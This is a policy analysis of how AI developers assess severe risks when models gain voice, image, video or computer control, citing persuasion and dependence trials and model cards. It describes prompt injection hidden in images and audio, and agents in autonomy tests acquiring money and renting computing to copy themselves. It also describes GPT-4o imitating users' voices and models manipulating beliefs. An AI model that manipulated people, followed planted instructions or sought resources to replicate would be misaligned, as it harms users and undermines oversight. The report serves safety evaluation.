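Other recent studies show that a spoken model can persuade, but not whether it persuades more than text. Frantzi and colleagues had people in the UK talk with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model a side but didn't tell it to persuade. Compared with a control group who only recorded their own views, people moved 0.96 points on a scale from 0 to 10 when the model argued that feminism had not gone far enough, and 0.38 points the other way when it argued the opposite. With no assigned side, the model still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

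The voice in that trial came from a separate speech generator, so GPT-4o had less control over its tone than a native voice model would. The trial also had no text group. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that AI changed people's minds in both text and audio conversations. But only 24 people took part in the audio version, and they could read a transcript during the conversation.

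Two newer designs could help identify the cause. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people talked by phone with persuasive AI agents that used the same prompt but had randomly assigned male or female voices. The same method could also show how much a voice's warmth or confidence matters. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) describes software that adds an avatar to a commercial voice service without changing the service's answers or audio. Researchers could use it to measure the effect of the face alone.

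There is even less evidence on generated video that people only watch. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that text conversations with an AI and human-made campaign videos lasting 30 to 60 seconds had practically identical effects. That suggests video can persuade people in a short time. However, the videos were real political advertisements, so the result may owe more to the people who made them than to the format. A faked video can also do harm without changing viewers' opinions, because they may wrongly believe that a politician said something.

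### How Google tests for harmful manipulation

Google's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro describes how the company applied its framework's threshold for manipulation. Google distinguishes the harm of bypassing someone's reasoning from the harm that results, which can be economic, physical, psychological or societal, such as damage to democracy. The framework covers only the resulting harm, and Google concentrated on a few high-risk areas where its experts thought severe harm was most plausible.

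Google then compared Gemini 3 Pro against earlier Gemini models and a baseline that used no generative AI, to see how effectively each could manipulate people. The new model was more effective than the baseline but not significantly more effective than its predecessors. It stayed below the alert threshold, which Google uses to identify models that may reach the critical level before the next assessment.

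Google's summary of the results gives one finding for the model as a whole and none for speech or video. This is enough to compare one text model with the next. But if Google gave the same model a new voice, the model's arguments and text result would stay the same, and any extra influence would come from the delivery. Google could measure that influence by extending its existing comparison with a group who hear the model. Each person would need to have more than one conversation, because Google's threshold concerns influence across a person's interactions with the model.

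### Four weeks of ChatGPT in text and voice

A model can become important to someone without changing their opinions. Frantzi and colleagues found that when GPT-4o flattered people or avoided challenging them, they enjoyed the conversation more and thought the model agreed with them, but their opinions changed no more than other people's. A reassuring voice could likewise make people want to come back to a model without making them easier to persuade.

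*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The engaging voice was more expressive and responded more warmly.

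The researchers measured loneliness on a scale of 1 to 4 and emotional dependence on a scale of 1 to 5. Dependence means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at being without it. They also measured problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that causes harm. The table compares the voices with text for people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot.

| Version | Average use per day | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
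|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 minutes | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 minutes | 0.04 lower | 0.07 lower | 0.03 lower |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 minutes | 0.03 lower | 0.11 lower | 0.04 lower |

At first sight, voice was slightly better for people than text, and dependence appeared lower with the engaging voice than with the neutral one. Many people would expect the opposite, so these results are a good reason not to assume that a warmer voice creates more dependence.

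But the comparison holds daily use constant, and the voices increased daily use. People spent about 40% longer with the engaging voice than with text. In every version, people who used the chatbot more were also lonelier and more dependent at the end. If the extra time caused some of that, holding use constant leaves out a harm that voice causes by keeping people talking. There is no such omission if dependent people simply talk more. The trial can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers didn't randomly assign how long people used the chatbot beyond the daily minimum.

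The advantage of voice also shrank with heavier use. Longer daily use was associated with a sharper drop in socialising and a sharper rise in problematic use for the neutral voice than for text.

Other features of the trial may have obscured some effects. Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after a week of use, so their analysis would miss any attachment that formed in the first few days. About 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice, so some of the results may reflect its novelty. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether any version was better or worse than using no chatbot. The two voices came with different instructions, which changed what the model said as well as how it sounded.

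A later paper, *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*, cites a four-week trial of text and two voice modes, apparently this one, as finding that the mode had no significant effect on loneliness or on socialising with real people. The March 2025 paper had reported slightly less loneliness with both voice modes, and a revised analysis may explain the difference. The loneliness result deserves little weight, and the gains in dependence were also small, about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

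The biggest difficulty is applying these results to voice products in 2026. Even the heaviest user in the trial averaged less than half an hour a day, and GPT-Live's daily limits allow subscribers far more.

OpenAI's reliance tests for GPT-Live, which produced mixed scores, don't fill this gap because they grade the model's replies, whereas the four-week trial measured changes in people. A model could reply appropriately to every lonely customer even if those customers stopped talking to anyone else.

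### Whether reliance belongs among the severe risks

In 2024, OpenAI discussed emotional reliance in the societal impacts section of the GPT-4o system card, separately from the risk categories in its framework. During early testing, someone told the model, "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought such attachments might help lonely people but could also affect healthy relationships, and that a model that remembered details about its users might make them more dependent on it. It promised further study but set no level of reliance that would delay a release. OpenAI has since removed persuasion, the most closely related risk category, from the framework.

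Capability thresholds don't suit reliance well, because dependence develops between a particular person and a product over weeks or months, whereas a model's ability to explain how to grow a pathogen is the same whoever is asking. Dependence varies with daily limits, memory and the person's circumstances as well as with the model. In the four-week trial, people's dependence at the first measurement strongly predicted their dependence at the end.

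It is also hard to say where harmful reliance begins. A blind person who uses the assistant every day to read labels relies on it heavily and may be much better off for it. After release, a developer can respond to most problems by shortening sessions or changing the voice, so reliance would probably not meet OpenAI's requirement that a harm be immediate or impossible to remedy.

That last argument is weaker than it looks. The scale that Fang and colleagues used counts distress at separation as part of dependence. If a company discovered the problem late and switched off the voice, it would therefore cause new harm, and the people most in need of a remedy would be hurt most.

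The number of users also matters. Suppose 100 million people talk to an assistant and it contributes to grave injury in one in 50,000 of them, for example by making a suicidal person more isolated. That would harm 2,000 people, the scale of harm OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent. Nobody has shown that voice assistants do this, and the rate might be zero. But Albrecht and colleagues cite research linking human-like AI characters to unhealthy attachment and self-harm ideation in vulnerable people, so looking for this risk is reasonable. Google already counts psychological harm as a possible outcome of manipulation.

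Reliance could also make persuasion more dangerous. The effects of a single conversation fade, so Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the real-world consequences of AI persuasion may depend on how often people talk to AI. If a customer talks to the assistant every night, it could renew the effect as it fades. If someone altered the model to favour a party or a product, the users most attached to the assistant would be the most exposed to that bias.

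On balance, a threshold like those for biology would be a poor way to handle emotional reliance, because no test before release could reliably show whether a model is above or below it. But a company can promise to reassess reliance whenever it adds a voice or a face, and decide in advance what result would make it delay or change the release.

The hypothetical company could offer the voice to a random half of a group of volunteers for two months and leave the other half with text. It should compare the two groups without adjusting for time spent, since the voice may itself increase that time. It should also let people talk for as long as the finished product would allow. Such a trial could detect a general rise in dependence but not an injury that affects one person in 50,000, because even a group of 5,000 volunteers would probably include no such case. To detect injuries that rare, the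 company would need to monitor its users after launch.

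## Cyber offence, voice fraud and autonomy

New modalities might matter for cyberattacks and for autonomy, which means a model's ability to carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. A model that can read a photograph can also read a computer screen, which lets it operate ordinary software. A persuasive, human-sounding voice is useful for fraud because it makes it easier to impersonate people by telephone. Pictures and sound also give attackers new places to hide instructions for an agent, a model that takes actions for its user.

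### Operating a computer from screenshots

A text model can use only software that accepts written commands. If it can also read screenshots and control a mouse and keyboard, it can use most programs that a person can. Anthropic offered this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. The company's *Developing a computer use model* argues that the feature mainly makes it easier for a model to apply skills it already has. Anthropic tested the model for biological, cyber and autonomy risks, with extra red teaming for computer use, and kept it at its existing safety level.

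Anthropic also warned that computer use might make later, more dangerous models riskier, and preferred to introduce it while the stakes were low. At the time, Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use on which people score 70% to 75%. A year later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) listed a score of 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so any conclusion that depended on the 2024 model's poor performance was soon out of date.

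OpenAI chose tests for Operator, an agent built on GPT-4o, whose results could plausibly change when the model controlled a screen. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI identified two such tests and adapted both for use with a screen. One was of whether the model could use biological design tools and suppliers, and the other was of whether it could acquire money and computing power to run copies of itself. OpenAI kept GPT-4o's ratings for cybersecurity and persuasion.

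Operator succeeded at 1% of the biology tasks. It reached a DNA supplier's upload page in all ten attempts. When asked to copy the start of a viral sequence from a public database, it found the page every time but never copied the letters correctly. In the autonomy test, GPT-4o had created a Bitcoin wallet in 86% of attempts using text, while Operator did so in 10%. Operator tended to read long codes off the screen and mistype them instead of copying and pasting. But it registered with a cloud provider and started a rented machine in 60% of attempts.

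OpenAI rated both risks Low, which was fair for that model. However, the ratings depended on the model's poor reading and typing, and a later model could read and type better without any new knowledge of biology or computing.

When OpenAI (2025) moved Operator to its stronger o3 model in May, it carried over o3's ratings, which were below High in every category. It noted that the agent had no built-in access to a terminal or coding environment. It also confirmed that the agent did worse than o3 on biology tests, a direct comparison that the GPT-Live card lacks. OpenAI was more cautious with the later ChatGPT agent, treating its launch as High in biology without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

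In October 2025, by contrast, Google declared its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model outside the scope of its safety framework because the model could only control browsers and mobile interfaces. This is a weak reason, since people can write and run programs in a browser. One of OpenAI's earlier tests required Operator to predict a protein's structure in Colab, Google's service for running code on a web page. Operator succeeded in two of ten attempts.

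Google could have made a better argument from the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model it had adapted. In any case, the separate product didn't last. *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Quiros, 2026) announced in June that computer use was now built into the main Flash model, which developers can also connect to other tools.

### What seeing the screen adds to text access

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what vision adds by giving agents the same 440 desktop tasks, in 18 applications, through a screen and through written commands. GPT-5.4 completed 59.1% of the tasks through the screen and 24.3% through commands. The best command-line agent, which used the newer GPT-5.5, completed 48.2%.

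Most of the command-line failures came from missing or faulty commands. After the researchers repaired these, using the tasks' grading checks as a guide, the best agent's score rose to 69.3%. That figure is an upper limit, but it suggests access to the screen had mostly made up for software that nobody had fully adapted for text agents.

Other comparisons support this reading. In *OpenComputer* (2026), GPT-5.4 completed 75.2% of 343 shared tasks by screen, more than a command-line agent, but took about twice as long. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), every command-line agent beat every screen agent on 45 phone tasks chosen to favour commands. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, gave the same models equivalent controls in both forms, and the scores differed by no more than four points.

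Vision therefore expands where a model can act more than it improves the model's skill. This matters little for finding and exploiting software flaws, because code and terminals are already text, so OpenAI had good reason to reuse GPT-4o's cyber rating for Operator. It matters more for autonomy, because an agent that has to open accounts, pay for services and fill in forms will repeatedly encounter pages designed for people.

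That reach may also extend beyond office software. Aggarwal and Welleck built programs that displayed three-dimensional scenes with buttons for moving around, and their screen agent finished between first and sixth in four research competitions, two of them in navigation. The scenes were digital, so the results don't show that the agent could control a robot in a real building.

OpenAI's framework now gives this kind of autonomy less weight than it did when Operator came out. In April 2025, OpenAI split its autonomy category and, of its parts, kept only self-improvement as a tracked risk. Long-range autonomy and self-replication became research categories, which have no High or Critical threshold. The replication test that OpenAI had adapted for Operator now falls under a category that cannot hold up a release by itself.

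### Impersonation by telephone

The best official figures on AI fraud come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Investment scams made up $632 million of that. Voices played a part in some of these scams, but so did written conversations and faked videos.

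The losses that the FBI links most directly to voice cloning are much smaller. Victims lost just over $5 million in "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Businesses lost about $30 million to AI-assisted payment fraud, which includes cloned voices as well as fake emails.

These totals are probably too low. PPC Land explains that the centre counted a complaint only if the person mentioned AI, and a victim who never realised a voice was cloned has no reason to. The undercount could be large. Reported losses to people impersonating government officials nearly doubled in 2025, to $798 million, but only $7 million of that came from complaints that mentioned AI. Criminals ran such scams before AI, though, so the rest isn't necessarily hidden AI fraud.

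Listeners seem to be bad at noticing synthetic voices. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people the openings of scam calls, half read by people and half by commercial AI voices. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. Most of them mistook six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI.

Listeners in the study couldn't reliably identify AI voices even though they had been asked to look for them, and someone who answers an unexpected call from the bank has had no such warning. But the study was small, and its only two human speakers were recruited online to read a script and may have sounded stilted, so it doesn't show that AI voices sound more human than people do.

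The AI voices in this study were also generic. OpenAI restricts GPT-4o to a few preset voices, which makes it hard to imitate a particular person, such as the victim's grandson. But a caller who claims to be from the tax office only has to sound plausible, because the victim doesn't expect to recognise the voice.

Automation removes the remaining constraint on voice fraud, which is the caller's time. Bhatti and colleagues describe an earlier system, ViKing, that connected a language model to a speech generator and a telephone line and got sensitive information from a substantial share of people in controlled experiments. The trial in which 4,300 people talked by phone with persuasive AI agents suggests that calling on this scale is now routine. OpenAI has let developers make outgoing calls with GPT-Live since November, so its monitoring of those accounts matters more for fraud than any limit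 on which voices they can use.

### Whether cyber thresholds count social engineering

OpenAI doesn't name social engineering, which means getting into a system by deceiving people, in its cyber thresholds. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws. OpenAI does name social engineering in its definition of long-range autonomy, as something a model might have to do during an attack.

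A deceptive phone call could still count towards the cyber threshold if it was one step in an automated attack. The FBI describes a related case in which job applicants disguise their voices in online interviews, apparently to gain access to company networks. Reported losses from AI-related employment scams were only about $13 million, but that figure excludes any damage done later with that access. A developer that tests its voice model only on software flaws would miss this kind of deception.

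Google DeepMind's method leaves more room to consider voice fraud because it divides high-impact attacks into steps and estimates how much AI could reduce the cost of each. If one step is a call to an employee, a convincing voice could lower that cost even if the model is no better at programming. Google DeepMind also has a separate threshold for harmful manipulation, which might cover a model that persuades victims to hand over money.

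Ordinary telephone fraud causes too little damage to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. All the AI-related losses reported to the FBI came to less than half a percent of the threshold, even if that threshold is taken to be only $200 billion. It is reasonable to cover such fraud under product policy, provided that the company tests for it before adding a voice.

### Instructions hidden in images and sound

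In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions in material that an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. Text-only agents face this problem too, but an agent that reads screenshots may also take instructions from a picture or an advertisement, and one that listens may take them from a recording playing nearby. A filter that checks only a page's text could miss instructions in images or audio.

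OpenAI found that the first Operator model was susceptible to 23% of the attacks in its test and the o3 version to 20%. These figures exclude the effect of the main defence, a separate monitor that examined each screenshot and paused the agent if something looked suspicious.

By September 2026, OpenAI had reported that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks (those in third-party material), compared with 96.23% before. The test differs from Operator's, so the two sets of figures don't form a trend. Astra's improvement is still impressive, as its failure rate fell to about one-eighteenth of what it was. But at the remaining rate, an attacker could expect roughly one success in 480 attempts, and a popular web page gives an attacker many attempts.

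These scores are also averages for indirect attacks in general, so they don't show how well Astra resists an instruction inside a picture or a sound. Its image tests instead cover a user who makes a forbidden request with the help of an image. To measure how resistance differs between formats, a developer could place the same harmless instruction in text, a picture and a recording, and count how often the agent follows each.

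A hidden instruction can do only as much damage as the agent's permissions allow. OpenAI trained Operator to ask for confirmation before consequential actions, and it asked in 92% of the cases that called for confirmation. The o3 version asked in 94%, including every financial transaction in the test. Google trained Gemini 3.5 Flash to resist hidden instructions. It also offers confirmation of sensitive actions and automatic stopping, but Quiros describes both as optional for business customers, so some agents will run without them.

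### The argument that a model can't run code

In its card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI dismissed cyber and self-improvement risks because image models can't usefully write and run code.

The argument is sound for self-improvement. A model reaches High in that category if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a capable research engineer would, and a picture generator plainly doesn't. The argument also works for automated attacks, because a model that only draws pictures can't carry them out.

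The argument based on the model's inability to run code is weaker for attacks that depend on deception. An attacker trying to get past a company's staff might use a forged document or a false photograph, neither of which contains code. The same card warns that the model's realism could make deepfakes more convincing. OpenAI addressed this risk through its content rules, which is defensible but unrelated to whether the model can run code.

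The argument also depends on which tools the product has at the time. The web search in thinking mode doesn't let Images 2.0 attack anything, but if OpenAI added a code tool, the reason for skipping the cyber test would no longer hold, even with the same image model. OpenAI did run a cyber test for Images 2.5, and it promised to reassess GPT-Live before adding tools.

Banning one tool may not be enough either, as the browser showed. The developer has to check whether the whole system can run code by any route, including through another model or a web page.

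### Which risks change without tools

The table compares a model that has only gained a new modality with one that can also act through tools.

| Risk | New modality alone | New modality with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Little change | Some change, mainly through access to graphical software |
| Self-improvement | Little change | Little change, because research code is already text |
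| Autonomy | Little change | Large change once the model can control what it sees |
| Impersonation and fraud | Large change with voice, some with images | Larger still, because the model can make the calls itself |
| Hidden instructions | Misleading answers | Harmful actions |

If the invented company adds only a camera and a voice, it can reasonably keep its cyber and autonomy results. It should test the voice for fraud straight away, because a criminal can play a synthetic voice over an ordinary phone call without giving the model any tools.

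The cyber and autonomy results need reassessing when the assistant gains control of a browser or a phone line. That may happen a year later, in an update that adds no modality. Much can depend on such an update; for example, OpenAI's description of Astra's Critical cyber ability includes the condition that the model has "the right tools and access".

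## Which developers tested again

Google has added pictures, speech and video to its Gemini models in quick succession. Google DeepMind's index lists eight model cards dated 2026 for Gemini models that produce one or more of these. For the severe risks of such a model, Google usually cites results for another model. In the May 2026 card for its main video model, it gave no severe-risk results at all. Google may still have tested that model, but outsiders have no results to check.

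### How Google words carry-over

Google DeepMind explained its reasoning most fully in December 2025, in the model card for Gemini 3 Flash. It noted that Flash was less capable than Gemini 3 Pro and wrote that "we can rely on results reported for Gemini 3 Pro". It then judged the release acceptable under its framework's rules for accepting risk.

Comparing general ability was reasonable for Gemini 3 Flash, because it produces only text. Google has since applied the same reasoning to models that generate images and speech, where general ability is a less reliable basis for comparison.

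### Image generators

Gemini 3 Pro Image, released in November 2025, builds on Gemini 3 Pro but produces images. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) states that "we perform testing following the guidelines" of the company's Frontier Safety Framework. The only result it then gives is for Gemini 3 Pro, which reached none of the framework's critical levels.

It is unclear whether anyone tested the pictures. Google may have run severe-risk tests on the image model without publishing them, or it may have meant that its guidelines allowed it to use the Gemini 3 Pro result. Google doesn't state that the image model is less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, or even that it is unlikely to reach a threshold.

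A test would have been useful because the new model was much better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, at explanatory diagrams. Google had people compare infographics from the two, and the resulting Elo ratings were 1268 for the new model and 1162 for the older one. On the usual chess formula for Elo ratings, people would prefer the new model's infographic about 65% of the time. Some of that lead may be due to web search, which Google had switched on for the new model.

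The new model also produced more factually accurate educational pictures and more legible text. Both improvements would make a picture more useful to a novice in a laboratory. Five months later, OpenAI's expert judged that some pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.0 might help such a novice.

In Google's favour, the model still made mistakes that would spoil a laboratory diagram. Small text was often blurry, long paragraphs came out badly, and it occasionally confused left and right. But a later version could fix these mistakes, so they would justify skipping a test only until the next release.

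Google supplied the missing comparison for its next image model, released in February 2026. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that assessments showed the model was "likely to perform similarly to Gemini 3.1 Pro". Because Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached no critical level, Google was confident that the image model was unlikely to reach one either.

"Similarly" is a weaker claim than "less capable". If two models perform about equally well overall, the new one may still be somewhat better at a particular dangerous task, so the conclusion depends on how far below the thresholds the tested model was. Google doesn't identify the assessments it relied on. This image model can return text as well as pictures, so Google could have given it the usual written biology questions, but reassuring results on those wouldn't show whether its pictures could help someone cause harm.

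Someone has to look at the model's pictures to judge them. Google already had experts rate the model's output on educational tasks in particular subjects. It could have asked a biologist to rate pictures of harmless laboratory procedures in the same way, which would have shown how well the model explains practical work without producing anything dangerous.

In Google's quality scores, the model's rating for factual infographics rose from 1074 to 1114 when reasoning and searches for text and images were switched on. Its rating for overall preference rose only from 1073 to 1079. The tools mainly made diagrams more accurate. Uplift depends on accuracy, so a severe-risk test of an image generator should include its search tools.

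Google tested the image models themselves for everyday harms. Both model cards list red teaming by specialists and checks by evaluators outside the development team. Google DeepMind describes red teaming Nano Banana 2, an image generator, on content safety, child safety and how the model represents people.

### Live speech and translation

Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which takes in live audio and video and answers aloud, is perhaps the Google model closest to the invented company's assistant. For its release in March 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) relied on the assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think, a mode for harder reasoning. Google said it did this because Flash Live was less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

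For adding a camera, this argument works better for Google than it would for the invented company. Google's Gemini 3 models could already process pictures and video, and its biology tests of Gemini 3 Pro had included SecureBio's virology questions, some of which come with photographs. The earlier results therefore reflect some use of images, but written questions with photographs can't measure how well a model guides someone through laboratory work in real time.

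The argument is weaker for the voice, because Google's framework has a threshold for manipulation and the company promotes the model's "human-like spoken responses".

Google tested Flash Live on speech directly by making an audio version of ComplexFuncBench, a written test in which a model makes a series of linked travel bookings. Flash Live scored 90.8%. Google could have converted its biology questions to audio too, as OpenAI could have for GPT-4o, but the card contains no such result.

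The setting a company tests also matters. Flash Live's published scores on Big Bench Audio, a test of reasoning about speech, were 95.9% when it could think at length and 70.5% with minimal thinking. Google doesn't specify which setting it used when it judged the model less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The higher setting would be the right choice for assessing severe risks, since an attacker would choose it too.

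Google refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the model's limitations, so it lists none specific to speech or live video, such as trouble with a noisy room.

Google made a better case for Gemini 3.5 Audio, a group of models that translate and transcribe speech. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (August 26, 2026) reports no "meaningful new" capabilities relevant to the company's thresholds and no "material increases in performance". This wording follows the trigger in Google's framework, so readers can see which rule the company applied.

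The conclusion is also plausible. A system that transcribes or translates speech is unlikely to give much help with a weapon, unless a user can get the underlying model to answer questions instead.

Google updated the comparison as it assessed newer models. An earlier version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card*, relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think. The August version uses Gemini 3.1 Pro and the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash.

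Google lists several limitations of the voices in Live Translate. They can be inconsistent, may shift after a long pause, and may get stuck on one speaker when several people talk in quick succession. OpenAI treated an unexpected change of voice in GPT-4o as a safety problem and added a classifier to stop it. The difference may be reasonable, because a translator that picks the wrong voice is mainly confusing, whereas GPT-4o sometimes imitated the person it was talking to. But a listener who hears the wrong voice could attribute a statement to the wrong person, which could matter a lot in a business negotiation.

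### How close the tested model was to a threshold

Carrying over earlier test results is safest when the tested model is far below the thresholds, and Gemini 3.7 Flash was not far below them. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the model reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another for cyberattacks. In the audio card, published 13 days later, Google reports only that the model reached no tracked or critical level.

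In weapons tests, experts got modestly more help from Gemini 3.7 Flash than from the web. Some obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios Google tested. Google still placed the model below the critical level because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it towards certain details.

That hardly matters for a translator but could matter a great deal for a live assistant with a camera, which might find such details in the picture without an expert's help. A developer that relied on Gemini 3.7 Flash's results for such an assistant would have little margin for error and would need to test whether camera input can replace some of the expert's guidance.

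Google also studied whether Gemini 3.7 Flash could manipulate people. In one-to-one conversations, the model somewhat influenced people's beliefs and behaviour, but stayed below the alert threshold. The model produces only text, so participants read its arguments unless Google attached a separate speech generator. Google cautioned that its tests might not show the model's full ability, but the result is still a useful baseline for testing a spoken version.

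In September 2026, Google released two Gemini Live models. Ouyang and Jaganathan (2026) presented them as Google's most advanced models for live dialogue in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*. Eight days later, Google released two speech generators, which Rechis and Cowen (2026) called the company's most expressive audio models yet in *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello*. All four models share a model card dated September 24.

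Older results are harder to apply to these models. A live model with extended thinking may answer more slowly but better, so it may not be much weaker than a flagship. A speech generator needs almost no dangerous knowledge, because it reads aloud text that someone else supplies. Its main risks are fraud and persuasion, which depend heavily on how expressive it is.

Google relies on earlier assessments for ordinary upgrades as well as for models that add voice or images. *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Google DeepMind's card for the main Flash model of the same generation, refers back to the assessment of Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google is therefore not treating its speech models less strictly than an ordinary upgrade, although an ordinary upgrade doesn't add a voice.

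### Gemini Omni and Veo

Google DeepMind released Gemini Omni Flash in May 2026. In the model card published that month, the company links to the Gemini 3 Pro report under the Frontier Safety Framework but doesn't mention the framework in the text. It doesn't claim that the report's findings apply to Omni. It also doesn't name a specific Gemini model as Omni's basis, so readers can't judge for themselves whether the findings apply.

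Google may have relied on its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, considered a video generator outside the framework, or run tests that it didn't publish. The May card is consistent with all three explanations, and Google could have added a sentence to specify which was correct.

The card's safety section is about content, mainly deliberate misuse and harmful results from innocent requests. Specialists outside the development team looked for weaknesses, and automated attacks supplemented their work. Google published no scores from this testing. It also postponed publishing Omni's general performance results until it offered the model to developers and businesses, although Omni was going straight into the Gemini app and YouTube. Google last updated the card on August 27.

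Omni can change what a person in an existing video says, but Google restricted this feature "for now" while it studied how to offer it responsibly. The headline of The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026) also described an avatar mode as held back. Withholding a feature can protect people better than filtering its output, because a filter will miss some faked speeches.

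However, Google advertises a feature with a similar effect. Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini Omni* explains that when a user supplies a video and a picture of a character, the character will match the user's movements and dialogue. If the filters let someone use a picture of a real politician, the result could be much like an edited speech. A company that withholds a feature for safety reasons should check whether users can get the same result another way.

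The product page also has prompts for science explainers, including one for an accurate clay animation of protein folding and one for a narrated video about the hippocampus, a part of the brain. A model that can explain science in video might also demonstrate a laboratory technique, so Google has reason to test Omni for that.

On November 5, Google released an update. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced 15-second clips, more consistent results and a 30% lower price. Oberoi (2026) reported in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* that clips could be 50% longer and that speech was more natural. Users could also edit a video over several rounds of conversation, and people without a subscription could try some of the new features.

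A fifteen-second video is short for a laboratory lesson, although Google's product page describes a way to extend videos. More natural speech and a lower price probably matter more for fraud. None of these changes is obviously the "meaningful new" capability that would require a full assessment under Google's framework. Several small updates can add up to a large change, so Google should compare each new version with the last one it assessed, not just the previous version.

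Google lists the model cards for Veo, its older line of video generators, in a separate group for image, music and video generation. The latest, for Veo 3.1 Lite, is dated April 2026. Google lists Omni with the Gemini models, under the description "Our most intelligent AI models". This weakens the argument that a framework for frontier models can leave Omni out because it only makes videos.

### The releases compared

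The table shows which severe-risk tests each company reported for a release and how it dealt with the remaining categories. Three of the releases let a model control a computer through screenshots.

| Date | Release | New severe-risk tests reported | Other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | OpenAI GPT-4V, image input | None | Weapons and self-replication carried over from GPT-4 |
| August 2024 | OpenAI GPT-4o, voice | Persuasion, in audio | Cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy rated from text tests |
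| October 2024 | Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | Biological, cyber and autonomy risks | None of these three carried over |
| January 2025 | OpenAI Operator, computer use | Biology and autonomy, through the screen | Cybersecurity and persuasion carried over from GPT-4o |
| March 2025 | OpenAI GPT-4o, image generation | None | All carried over from GPT-4o |
| October 2025 | Google Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | None | Declared outside the framework |
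| November 2025 | Google Gemini 3 Pro Image | None for the image model | Result for Gemini 3 Pro given |
| February 2026 | Google Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | None by category | Carried over from Gemini 3.1 Pro, as similar |
| March 2026 | Google Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | None by category | Carried over from Gemini 3.1 Pro, as more capable |
| April 2026 | OpenAI ChatGPT Images 2.0 | Biology, by expert review of pictures | Cybersecurity and self-improvement ruled out by argument |
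| May 2026 | Google Gemini Omni Flash | None | Not mentioned |
| July 2026 | OpenAI GPT-Live | None | Comparison with GPT-5.5, its safeguards and limits on tools |
| August 2026 | Google Gemini 3.5 Audio | None by category | Carried over from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash |
| September 2026 | OpenAI ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Biology and cybersecurity, with answers inside pictures | Self-improvement ruled out by argument |

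The table leaves out Gemini 3.8 Audio, Omni 1.2 Flash and Veo, as well as Anthropic's image input and voice mode. It also leaves out Meta, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Chinese developers such as Alibaba and ByteDance, so it can't show how common Google's or OpenAI's approach is in the industry. The omitted companies' published frameworks can't show this either, because a rule about when to test is not evidence that a company tested.

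Companies are easiest to compare on computer control, because three of them added much the same ability within a year. Anthropic tested for three risks, OpenAI tested for the two it thought screen access could change, and Google reported no tests. The products differed somewhat, but not enough to explain the differences in testing.

OpenAI's choice is the most useful example for other companies. It didn't repeat every test, but it still found out what the new ability could and couldn't do. A company that carries over all its earlier test results doesn't learn the new feature's limits, so it can't tell when an improvement has removed one.

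### What outside assessors cover

Independent organisations already test voice models, mostly for usefulness. Scale AI and Artificial Analysis, two firms that evaluate AI models, ran two of the three audio tests that Google reported for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. These two tests measure how well the model follows a spoken conversation and reasons about sound compared with its rivals, but not whether it could help someone cause severe harm.

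Outside evaluations of severe risks cover speech and video less well than text and images. METR and Apollo Research concentrated on text and vision in GPT-4o, and SecureBio's virology test includes photographs but no speech or video.

Academic researchers have studied refusals more thoroughly than capabilities. Pan and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro gave more harmful answers as the researchers combined more modalities. Wang and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni refused equally well in text and speech. These results are relevant to a developer's argument only if it depends on refusals.

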